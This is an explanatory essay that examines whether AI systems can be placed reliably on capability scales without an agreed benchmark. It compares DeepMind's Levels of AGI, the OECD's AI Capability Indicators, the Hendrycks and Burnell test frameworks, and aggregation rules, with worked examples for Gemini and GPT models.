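# Whether AI capability levels can be assigned reliably without a standard benchmark

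## What it takes to place an AI system at a level

A capability level is a named category on an ordered scale that describes how much an AI system can do, such as "competent" or "expert". Researchers and developers use capability levels to compare systems and describe progress, and some companies tie safety precautions to them. A common model for these scales is the car industry's scale of driving automation, which runs from no automation to a car that needs no driver. General AI capability has several such scales but no agreed test for which level a system has reached, so people disagree about how far to trust any given placement.

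The best-known scheme comes from Google DeepMind. "Position: Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed a grid for sorting systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. The grid's two dimensions are performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance. Generality has only two values. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills.

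| Level | Performance | Narrow systems, as placed in 2023 | General systems, as placed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people working through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
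| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

The percentiles refer to adults who already have the skill in question. A system's written English, for example, counts against people who are literate and fluent in English, not against everybody. A general system has to reach the percentile on most cognitive tasks, so its level is a kind of minimum, and it may do far better on some of them. (Level 4 was "Virtuoso" until a 2025 revision of the paper.)

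The placements in the table are out of date, but they show how the scheme works. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level and handled mathematics and factual questions at the Emerging level. Most tasks fell into the lower group, so they classed the chatbots as Emerging AGI. They also placed the same kind of model in the Competent Narrow cell for the tasks it did well. Readers have since reported these placements differently. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), for example, reports the 2023 verdict as "Competent" narrow AI and no level of AGI.

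It is also hard to tell when a level was assigned. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* notes that even the 2025 revision places AI at Emerging AGI and not yet at Competent. But the revision still dates that assessment to September 2023, so it is weak evidence about 2025 systems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, is more current. It uses Competent AGI as its working definition of "AGI" and describes today's models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. However, that description comes from its discussion of terms, not from a test.

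### What the paper left open

In the caption to their 2023 grid, Morris and colleagues call the assignment of systems to cells "approximate" and add that unambiguous classification will require a standardized benchmark. They did not offer one. They thought the job immensely complex and wanted a wide range of organizations and disciplines to have a say in it. Their aim was to clarify what such a benchmark should measure.

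*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a measurement process from Wallach and colleagues. Researchers start with a loose background concept, make it precise, design an instrument to measure it, and only then take measurements. The 2023 paper got partway through the second stage, making the concept precise, but still placed example systems at levels without an instrument to measure them.

Morris and colleagues listed three unanswered questions: which tasks make up generality, what proportion of them a system must master, and whether any are compulsory.

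People who agree on every score can still assign a system different levels if they disagree about the proportion of tasks on which it must reach the required performance. The paper's definition of the levels says "most" tasks. Its discussion of tests says it expects the required share to be very high, though probably below 100 percent, but gives no figure. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a system matches the median skilled adult on 70 of them. The system is a Competent AGI under a simple majority rule but still Emerging under a 90 percent rule.

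Making some tasks compulsory could change the answer again, since the 30 failures might include every task that involves learning a new skill. The paper treats such abilities as prerequisites for generality but leaves open whether a benchmark must require them. An assessor who wanted to make them compulsory would also have few tests to use, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, see large gaps in the existing benchmarks for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition.

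Nobody can list everything a general system might do, so Morris and colleagues wanted a "living" benchmark, with a procedure for agreeing on new tasks. That seems sensible, but an unchanged system could drop a level because the list of tasks grew.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees and propose dividing it into six grades, from no ability in any domain to the whole range of human cognitive tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both fall in the grade for mastery of several task domains. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) still presents this scale alongside the older one, so the finer scale has not replaced it. The finer grades separate "the majority of domains" from "all domains", which answers part of the question about proportions. However, they depend only on whether an agent operates "successfully"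 in a domain, not on how well it performs, which the 2023 percentiles were meant to specify.

### The steps of a placement

Whatever the scheme, someone who places a system at a level has to make six choices, openly or not.

1. Choose the tasks. The 2023 paper asks for cognitive and metacognitive tasks that resemble things people value in real life, but gives no list.
2. Fix the test conditions, such as the instructions, the time allowed and the tools. Burnell and colleagues would give people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and tools. They point out that a system with internet access, asked about historical events, shows how well it can search and not what it remembers.
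3. Choose the comparison group, the people against whose results the system is ranked. "Skilled adults" is the 2023 answer, and other schemes choose differently.
4. Score each task. For a percentile scheme this means finding where the system falls in the spread of human results.
5. Combine the scores. The rule for doing so is the aggregation rule, and it might be an average, a count of tasks passed or the lowest score.
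6. Apply the cut scores. A cut score is the score at which one level ends and the next begins. Zieky and Perie (2006), in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, describe cut scores as selected points on a test's scale, and "selected" is the important word: somebody has to pick them.

The last two steps can come in either order. The 2023 scheme applies a percentile threshold to each task and then needs a second threshold for the share of tasks passed. It specifies the percentiles but not the required share.

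Figures in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) show how much a model's placement depends on these steps. "Jaggedness" here means an uneven mix of strengths and weaknesses relative to people. The paper subtracts the human average from a model's score on a task, then divides by the human standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores spread). It does this for two earlier Google models on AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics contest, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. On AIME, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On the puzzles, people averaged 64.2 percent and the model scored 41 percent, about one standard deviation below them.

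If human scores follow a normal curve, as the paper assumes, these numbers convert into percentiles and so into the levels of 2023:

| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 (Expert) | −1.02 (Emerging at best) | 0.49 (Competent) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 (Expert) | 0.47 (Competent) | 1.38 (Expert) |

Two tasks are far too few to place a model at a level, and the paper gives the figures only to illustrate its method. The comparison groups are also not the "skilled adults" of the 2023 definition. Even so, an assessor who averages the scores puts each model one level higher than an assessor who uses the weakest score. The 2026 paper favors something like the weakest score, since it holds that the "floor" of general capability determines the level. That is hard to reconcile with a rule about "most tasks", which lets a system fail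 some of them.

Cut scores also create a problem, because a small difference in score can change the level. Gemini 3 Pro's mathematics result is at about the 98.9th percentile on the normal curve, and it missed the Exceptional level by about an eighth of one contest question.

An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so it covers the choice of tasks, how to score them and sometimes how to combine the scores. A standard benchmark is one whose users have agreed in advance on all six choices: the tasks, the test conditions, the human comparison, the scoring rule, how to combine scores and the cut scores. Two laboratories using it could no longer make these choices differently.

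A convention on the required share of tasks would settle the 70-out-of-100 case immediately, without new tests, but good tests of learning or social cognition take work to build. Some variation would remain under any agreement. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can give very different results when it repeats the same task, particularly a complex one with many steps.

### Agreement, correctness and use

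Reliability is how closely repeated or independent assessments agree. Validity is how well an assessment measures what its makers say it measures.

The 2023 placement of DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, shows how assessors could agree without establishing that a level is correct. Morris and colleagues estimated it as Expert because it produced better images than most people can draw. Ten assessors would probably all accept that comparison. But Expert means the 90th percentile of adults who have the skill, and a picture can beat most people's drawings while falling well short of a good illustrator's. DALL-E 2 may have been Expert, but the assessors' agreement would be no evidence of it.

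*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists annotators' mistakes, gaming and contamination (test material that has leaked into a model's training data) as threats to reliability, and suggests that many separate benchmarks together should give a better estimate than any one of them. Combining benchmarks reduces the effect of random mistakes, but it helps less with contamination, which tends to push scores upward, because averaging does not remove an error that the benchmarks share.

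Averaging benchmark scores does not help if the benchmarks measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, found that benchmarks often define their key concepts poorly. A level based on such scores could be perfectly repeatable and still measure the intended ability poorly.

Agreement between assessors is the easiest thing to check, because several people can place the same system independently and compare their answers without needing to know the correct level.

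It is harder to establish whether the assessors are right, because that requires a fixed definition of the levels and evidence from outside the assessment, such as results on new tasks or in actual work. A fixed definition makes it possible for an assessor to misclassify a system. Without one, it is unclear that either camp has made a mistake about the system that passes 70 tasks out of 100.

Whether a placement is good enough depends on what it will be used for. The main American guide to testing, the American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), includes use in its definition of validity. As quoted in a textbook chapter, *Validity*, the definition requires evidence and theory to support a reading of the scores for a proposed use. A teacher choosing a mathematics tutor can ignore the eighth of a question that separates Gemini 3 Pro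 from the next level, but a regulator who imposes safety duties at "Exceptional" cannot, because that gap would determine whether the duties apply.

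## The view that informed judgement is good enough

On one view, most people who use capability levels are more like the teacher than the regulator. They want to know roughly what a system can do, and they can learn that from someone who has used it widely, read its test results and seen it fail. Morris and colleagues make most of the argument for this view. They want a benchmark in the long run, but they have already assigned levels to nearly twenty AI systems without one.

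The argument has four premises:

1. To show that a system is below a level, an assessor only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.
2. A system that passes most tasks at some level of performance, including new tasks that the testers add, has that level "for practical purposes".
3. Levels are coarse, so small errors of judgement rarely change a placement.
4. A shared vocabulary is useful before anyone can measure precisely.

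The 2023 paper never states the premise about coarse levels, but anyone who publishes "approximate" placements needs something like it.

### Ruling a level out

The rule about failures fits badly with the paper's own definition of the levels, which requires success on "most" tasks, not all. If a level requires passing 90 percent of a list of 100 tasks, it takes 11 failures to show that a system hasn't reached the level. Even a system that qualifies by passing exactly 90 percent of tasks will fail at least one of ten randomly chosen ones about 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

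Morris and colleagues write "tasks" in the plural, so perhaps they mean that the assessor has to find enough failures. That is reasonable, but the assessor then needs to know how many are enough. Under the 90 percent rule, five failures in twenty random tasks would be fairly good evidence against the level, because a system that only just qualifies would fail five or more about 4 percent of the time. Five failures that a critic collected over a month would be much weaker evidence, because nobody knows how many successes the critic also saw.

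A system that fails even one compulsory task falls short, however well it does on other tasks. Learning new skills could be one such task. But people would first have to agree on which tasks are compulsory, and that agreement would already be part of a standard benchmark.

### Inferring a level from broad success

The premise about passing most tasks is stronger, mainly because some of those tasks are new. Developers can train a system on tasks they know about, but not on tasks that a tester invents afterwards. Morris and colleagues accept that a system could pass all this testing and still fail some other test. They think the undiscovered failures at some point become so specialized or atypical that they are "practically irrelevant", and point out that people's abilities are uneven too, yet people still count as generally intelligent.

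The strength of the evidence from new tasks depends on how many there are and who picks them. If a system passes 30 out of 30 new tasks chosen at random from everything the level covers, that rules out a failure rate above about 10 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence. This is decent support for a 90 percent rule, but it does not show that the remaining failures are atypical. Testers also can't sample at random from everything a level covers, because nobody can list it all. They pick tasks that they can think of and know how to score. Morris and colleagues suspect that open-ended and interactive tasks are closer to real life but harder to turn into a benchmark, so testers' samples probably include too few of them.

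The argument also has a gap, because its premise is about systems that pass most of an "envisioned" AGI benchmark, which nobody has built. Someone who places a system by judgement has to assume that wide informal experience is an adequate substitute. This assumption is defensible for a chatbot that huge numbers of people use every day for many purposes, since a serious and common weakness would be hard to miss. It is much less safe for a new model that only its developer has used.

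### How much error the levels can absorb

The Competent level runs from the 50th to the 90th percentile. If an assessor's estimate is off by at most five percentile points, any system between the 55th and 85th percentiles, which is three quarters of that range, still gets the right level. The Expert level runs only from the 90th to the 99th percentile, so a five-point error in the wrong direction could put any Expert system at the wrong level.

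Informed judgement looks more reliable if assessors' errors are in scores rather than percentile ranks. On a normal curve, the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles lie 0, 1.28 and 2.33 standard deviations above the average. Competent and Expert therefore cover about equally wide ranges of scores, and an error of a tenth of a standard deviation would seldom move a system out of either range.

The premise holds for small errors, but an assessor who uses the wrong comparison group or defines the task differently can be off by more than a whole level.

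### A vocabulary before a measurement

Morris and colleagues compare their levels to those for driving automation, which they credit with making discussions of policy and progress clearer. They also sort other people's definitions of AGI into their own grid, which shows how a shared vocabulary can help without any measurement. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the language models of 2023 already were AGI, and their definition corresponds to Emerging AGI. OpenAI's charter, which requires systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, is closer to Exceptional AGI. People who hold these two definitions could agree on everything that current systems can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists. With the levels, they can see that they mean different things by the word.

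This is the best of the four premises, but it supports having levels, not assigning a system to a particular one. The driving comparison has the same limit. A car's level depends on how much of the driving it leaves to a person, which is largely a design choice, but an AI system's percentile among skilled adults has to be measured.

### DALL-E 2 as a worked case

Morris and colleagues explain their placement of DALL-E 2 more fully than most of the others. They put it at Expert because its drawings were better than most people's. They ruled out Exceptional because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible or nonsensical text. They added that in practice it might be only Competent, since most users could not write the prompts (text instructions) that produced its best images. As evidence, they cited user studies and a marketplace where skilled prompt writers sold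 their work.

These observations come from people who knew the system, but they don't point to a single level. Drawing better than most people is enough only for Emerging, and the paper makes no comparison with adults who can draw. The rating may reflect how professional the pictures looked, but a reader cannot check that.

It is also unclear why six-fingered hands should rule out the 99th percentile but not the 90th, since even an average illustrator gets the fingers right. Morris and colleagues state their rule about failures for general systems, but if it also applied to DALL-E 2, the hands would count against a rating of Competent as well as Expert. They instead treated the hands as a moderate deduction from an otherwise impressive record. That is sensible, but another assessor could have deducted more.

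The choice between Expert and Competent reflects whether the assessor imagines a skilled user or an ordinary one, rather than any real disagreement about ability. The paper's principle of judging a system's potential, not its deployment, favors Expert. But it also concludes from DALL-E 2 that benchmarks should approximate performance in deployment, which favors Competent.

A defender of judgement could reply that the exact level hardly mattered, because anyone who read the passage learned that DALL-E 2 made impressive pictures, had trouble with hands and text, and took skill to use. That was true and useful to know in 2023, but it came from the explanation, and someone who saw only the word "Expert" in the grid would have missed it. Morris and colleagues seem to recognize this problem for general systems, since they recommend that a model's documentation describe its mixture of performance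 levels.

### Who does the judging

Informed people often have a stake in the level a system is given. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores several definitions of AGI against a common set of criteria, rates the DeepMind levels highly for building generality into the definition. It is more critical of how the levels would be applied, because the levels' creators work at a laboratory with an interest in how its own systems are placed, nobody else certifies the placements, and there is no procedure for appeal.

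Claims about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 raise the same problem. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Both men know a great deal about AI and have a commercial interest in whether AGI has arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold.

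Even a careful judge would have found the evidence complicated. ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments and work out its goals without instructions, so it is close to the "new tasks" that Morris and colleagues had in mind. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the organizers' standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Someone relying on judgement alone can declare that AGI has arrived without saying which of these scores they are using.

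### The OECD's indicators

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that also runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, has tried to make expert judgement more orderly and independent. In June 2025 it released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that each cover a broad human ability such as language or vision. Each scale has five levels, with a written description of each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieval by Google Search. Level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability.

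The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how the organization developed its scales over five years with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts. Another 25 researchers reviewed the results in late 2024, some covering the whole framework and others single scales in their own field. The OECD chose abilities over tasks because a modern economy contains thousands of tasks and most of them draw on several abilities at once. With abilities, it also doesn't have to list everything a general system might do.

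Ideally, the OECD would base each scale on formal tests that people and AI systems both take. Such tests do not exist for many of the abilities, so the experts used the available evidence, including competitions and studies of individual systems, and filled the gaps with their own judgement. They also judged whether the existing tests were relevant. The OECD had previously asked computer scientists to judge whether AI could answer the questions in its adult skills survey.

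The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* explains the ratings that the experts settled in November 2024. Each rating describes the best that AI could do at the time, so the levels on different scales are based on different kinds of system.

| Scale | Level, November 2024 | Systems at that level | Main shortcomings noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | language models such as GPT-4o | weak analytical reasoning, false statements |
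| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o, Sony's robot dog AIBO | no body (GPT-4o), basic problem solving (AIBO) |
| Problem solving | 2 | rule-based systems, for example in logistics | success only in narrow domains |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing system | language models typically one level lower |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | language models, AI agents | trouble with unfamiliar information |
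| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | language models | no gradual learning from experience |
| Vision | 3 | specialized vision systems | large changes in lighting or objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | factory robot arms | clutter, changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | delivery robots, industrial automation | tasks with several steps, work with people |

The OECD's approach is a clear improvement on the 2023 grid. The OECD, which does not sell AI models, published a description of every level and a reason for every rating, so critics can at least see what they disagree with. It also did not combine the nine ratings into an overall level.

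### Where the judgement comes in

The experts still had to decide when a system had done enough to reach a level. The overview chapter requires a system to show "most aspects" of the ability described at that level, consistently and reliably. On the language scale, the experts put language models at the threshold between levels 2 and 3. The models had many of the abilities described at level 3 but reasoned poorly, made things up and could not learn as they went along. The experts rated them at 3 because they met most of the description.

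The methods chapter of the same report has a stricter rule, under which AI at a given level can reproduce *all* aspects of the ability up to that level, though an individual system may lack some of them. Under that rule, it is hard to see how language could have reached level 3, since the leading systems all shared the same gaps. The language rating therefore depends on the difference between "most" and "all", which also causes trouble in the 2023 paper.

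The experts treated false statements, or "hallucinations", differently on different scales. On the language scale, they rated language models at level 3 even though the models hallucinated. On the problem-solving scale, the models met some of the requirements for level 3, but the experts considered them too brittle because of hallucinations. The OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a post by the project's team, puts them at level 1 on that scale, below old-fashioned rule-based systems. A false statement may do more damage to a solution than to a conversation. But the scales are also inconsistent about the level at which the problem should be solved. The knowledge scale places the fix at level 5, while the metacognition scale requires systems to evaluate knowledge critically by level 3. The OECD acknowledges the mismatch and says that later versions may have to harmonize the scales.

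The OECD explains that the ratings in the table fall in a narrow range partly because of how it built the scales. Its experts put the steps that AI had already taken at the lower levels and the remaining ones at the upper levels, so the ratings were bound to fall somewhere in the lower middle. The step from 2 to 3 isn't necessarily as large as the step from 4 to 5, and a 3 in vision doesn't mean the same amount of progress as a 3 in creativity. The table therefore doesn't show that AI was about halfway to human ability in late 2024.

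The OECD also acknowledges that social interaction and creativity lack formal assessments, while language and vision have had benchmarks for decades. Experts often estimated the higher levels without solid measures of performance. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. The OECD expects many researchers to disagree with its ratings or with how it divided abilities among the levels. Its overview gives one rating per scale and doesn't report how many experts would have preferred another, so readers cannot tell whether a rating was unanimous or narrowly chosen.

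The OECD criticizes DeepMind's definition of superhuman AGI, a system that outperforms all people, as difficult to measure in practice. It suggests that level 5 on all nine of its own scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. But its scales rely most on estimates at the upper levels, where measures are lacking. Replacing DeepMind's vague phrase with nine detailed descriptions helps, but someone would still have to judge whether a system met them.

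### The updates planned for 2026

The OECD knew that the ratings would go out of date quickly, so it planned to update them at the beginning of 2026 and regularly after that. It also planned to recruit a panel of experts, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, and survey them every month about abilities that public benchmarks do not cover. In 2026 it would hold a workshop on the levels that most needed new tests, and it would start developing those tests in 2027.

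There is little sign that these plans stayed on schedule. In early 2026 the team posted a notice on a European Commission forum, *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, in which it was still asking for evidence and calling the indicators a beta version. The notice lists two priorities for the year, updating the indicators and linking them to job tasks, and mentions neither the panel nor the workshop. The work on jobs did go ahead. The OECD scheduled a conference session for April 1 on a database of occupations, *AI's Implications for work* (2026), and in May it published *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which estimates how close AI is to meeting the requirements of different occupations. As of June 2026, the project's web page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, featured the exposure measure but no new ratings, panel or workshop. The panel or the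 workshop may have started without being announced there.

The delay weakens one of the main practical arguments for judgement, that experts can answer now while a good test takes years to build. By June 2026 the published ratings were 19 months old. The experts considered an early preview of OpenAI's o1, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They left its successor o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 for the next edition, so the ratings leave out almost everything that reasoning models have done since.

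## The view that a standard set of tests must come first

Other researchers want to build the tests before anyone assigns levels. They worry mainly that people who judge without a test can change the criteria after seeing what a system does. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls AGI a "constantly moving goalpost" because the requirements shift each time AI masters something that people thought took human intelligence. Burnell and colleagues think the lack of a clear way to measure progress encourages subjective claims. If people agreed on the tasks and the pass mark in advance, anyone could check an announcement like Jensen Huang's against a score.

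Both papers propose such a set of tests and divide general intelligence into ten abilities drawn from research on people. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the abilities and the points for each, while Burnell and colleagues focus on how to test them.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory by giving many people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. Each group suggests an underlying ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. Almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians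 give to individuals now follow it to some extent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without this literature, so Hendrycks and colleagues fill a gap by using it. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, is one of Hendrycks's co-authors.

The framework scores each of ten broad abilities out of ten points, and the total is the "AGI score". A score of 100 percent means AGI.

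| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognizing letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
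| Long-term memory storage | keeping new information over time | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling ideas quickly, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The paper splits each ability into narrower ones with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe), and one each for planning and adaptation. One theory-of-mind question describes a shopper who picks up a can of chips that have gone moldy inside, and asks whether she is likely to know about the mold. The test of adaptation is a card-sorting task in which the test-taker must infer an unstated rule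 from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 lost the one point for adaptation and two of the four for induction.

These questions are only examples. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately describe tasks instead of publishing a fixed dataset, and they expect people to grade systems by hand with the best tests available at the time. They usually treat success on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient for a task. A description should stay useful longer than a list of questions that developers can train on.

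The disadvantage is that two graders can choose different questions or set different standards for passing. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that people will arrive at their own scores, and leave readers to decide whether a grader was reasonable. So the framework still relies on informed judgement, but about smaller questions, such as whether GPT-5's voice deserved two points out of three. The grading can also be too coarse to show progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got zero out of four for avoiding hallucinations, so the scores don't show whether GPT-5 hallucinated less often.

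### A procedure for testing

Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. They add problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the others. They hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

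Their procedure has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate particular abilities, stay private and vary in difficulty and format. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large and representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms.

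The result is an ability profile, a set of ten separate scores with no overall total. Burnell and colleagues also want each score reported with its uncertainty, which they attribute to badly written or too similar tasks, tests that measure something other than the intended faculty, and the randomness of AI systems' answers. Readers could then see when a system might fall on either side of a cut score.

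Neither proposal settles all six of the choices that a standard benchmark has to settle:

| Choice | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | described, with examples; graders pick the questions | requirements only; many tests do not exist yet |
| Test conditions | largely up to the grader | the same for people and AI |
| Comparison group | a "well-educated adult" | adults with upper secondary education or more |
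| Scoring | points for each narrow ability | percentage of people outperformed |
| Combining scores | sum with equal weights | no total; several methods possible within a faculty |
| Cut scores | 100 percent for AGI, none below it | none; the median and 99th percentile serve as examples |

The two papers are fairly complementary. Someone could use Burnell and colleagues' procedure to test the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list, and would still mainly need the questions themselves and cut scores for the levels below AGI.

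### The missing tests

Burnell and colleagues found useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but large gaps in other areas, and many of the useful benchmarks are public. They concluded that existing benchmarks were not enough to evaluate AI reliably. By their standard, nobody could have properly assigned a capability level to an AI system in March 2026.

To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, social cognition and executive functions. Burnell and colleagues announced the contest together with their paper. Entrants had a month, and results were due on June 1.

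*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes Turn Bench, a set of simple games whose rules or goals change partway through, which won the prize for executive functions. In one group of games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. After the goal changed, Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It described this as a critical mistake and then kept building. In the other group, the player must learn by trial and error which creatures beat which, and some models failed to adjust when the pattern reversed.

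Turn Bench is a clever test of whether a system can change its plans, but it shows that a good idea for a test still needs much work. Only five people tried the games, and they found the battles trivial, so their results can't show what separates the 50th percentile from the 90th. zxsimon also thinks a good test should either closely resemble real use or give stable results when the prompt and context change, and says that Turn Bench does neither.

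Published scores have not kept up with new models either. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still took its figures from their 2025 results. Hendrycks and colleagues had predicted that no system was likely to reach 100 percent within a year. That year is over, and no 2026 model has an official score to compare with the prediction. The tests-first approach has therefore run into the same problem as the OECD's expert ratings, because somebody has to grade each new model by hand, although anyone may do it.

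### How the aggregation rule decides the level

Suppose a level called "halfway to AGI" had a cut score of 50 percent. GPT-5 reaches it comfortably if assessors average its scores across the ten abilities. If they require at least 50 percent in most abilities, it just misses, because it scores that high in only five. If they require at least 50 percent in every ability, its zero for long-term memory storage rules it out. GPT-4 fails under all three rules.

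Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the average because it lets a system make up for a complete failure in one ability with strength in another. The paper replaces it with a family of averages:

AGI_p = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the n abilities, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores' product. As p goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati recommends averaging AGI_p over all values of p from −1 to 1 to get a combined score.

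| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27% | 57% |
| Abilities with at least half marks | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Abilities with full marks | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Fourati's combined score | 7% | 24% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest ability | 0% | 0% |

Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 percent for GPT-5. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so the paper replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth of full marks. With a floor of one hundredth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39 percent, and nothing about GPT-5 determines which floor is right. The combined score has the same weakness because it includes the geometric mean and even stricter rules.

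The geometric mean is also very sensitive to small improvements in the weakest ability. If GPT-5 gained three points for long-term memory storage, its ordinary average would rise from 57 to 60 percent, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54 percent. The change in the average may be too small, since learning to remember things would be a major advance, but a 54-point rise seems too large when memory storage would still be at 30 percent.

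Fourati supports the combined score by noting that GPT-5's 24 percent is closer than 58 percent to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of visual puzzles on which two versions scored about 18 and 10 percent. This is weak evidence, because the share of puzzles a model solves and its average over ten abilities have no common unit, and an easier benchmark could have matched the 58 percent instead.

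The 58 percent is one point above the total in the current version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper. Fourati's other nine scores imply that the extra point was for working memory, raising it from four points to five. GPT-5 would then have half marks in six abilities and would pass the majority rule after all. So one point out of a hundred can change the level, in a framework that leaves the grading to judgement.

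The rules do give the same result at the top, because a system can only average 100 percent if it has full marks in every ability. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI therefore doesn't depend on how they combine the scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies the definition in this way and finds that the systems tested in 2025 fall short, since they don't match the well-educated adult across the whole profile. The choice of rule matters for every level below AGI, and for any statement about how much progress a system has made.

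Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 percent but a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile alongside the total. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several mental abilities, also found clearly different profiles across its seven categories among models with similar overall scores. Someone choosing between two such models would learn little from a single level.

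### Degrees of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want finer grades of generality because people need to know how general an agent is in order to forecast its effects. Their scale, excluding the grade for no ability, is as follows.

| Grade | What the agent masters | Examples given |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | one task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | a set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
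| G.4 | most human cognitive domains | none |
| G.5 | all human cognitive domains | none |

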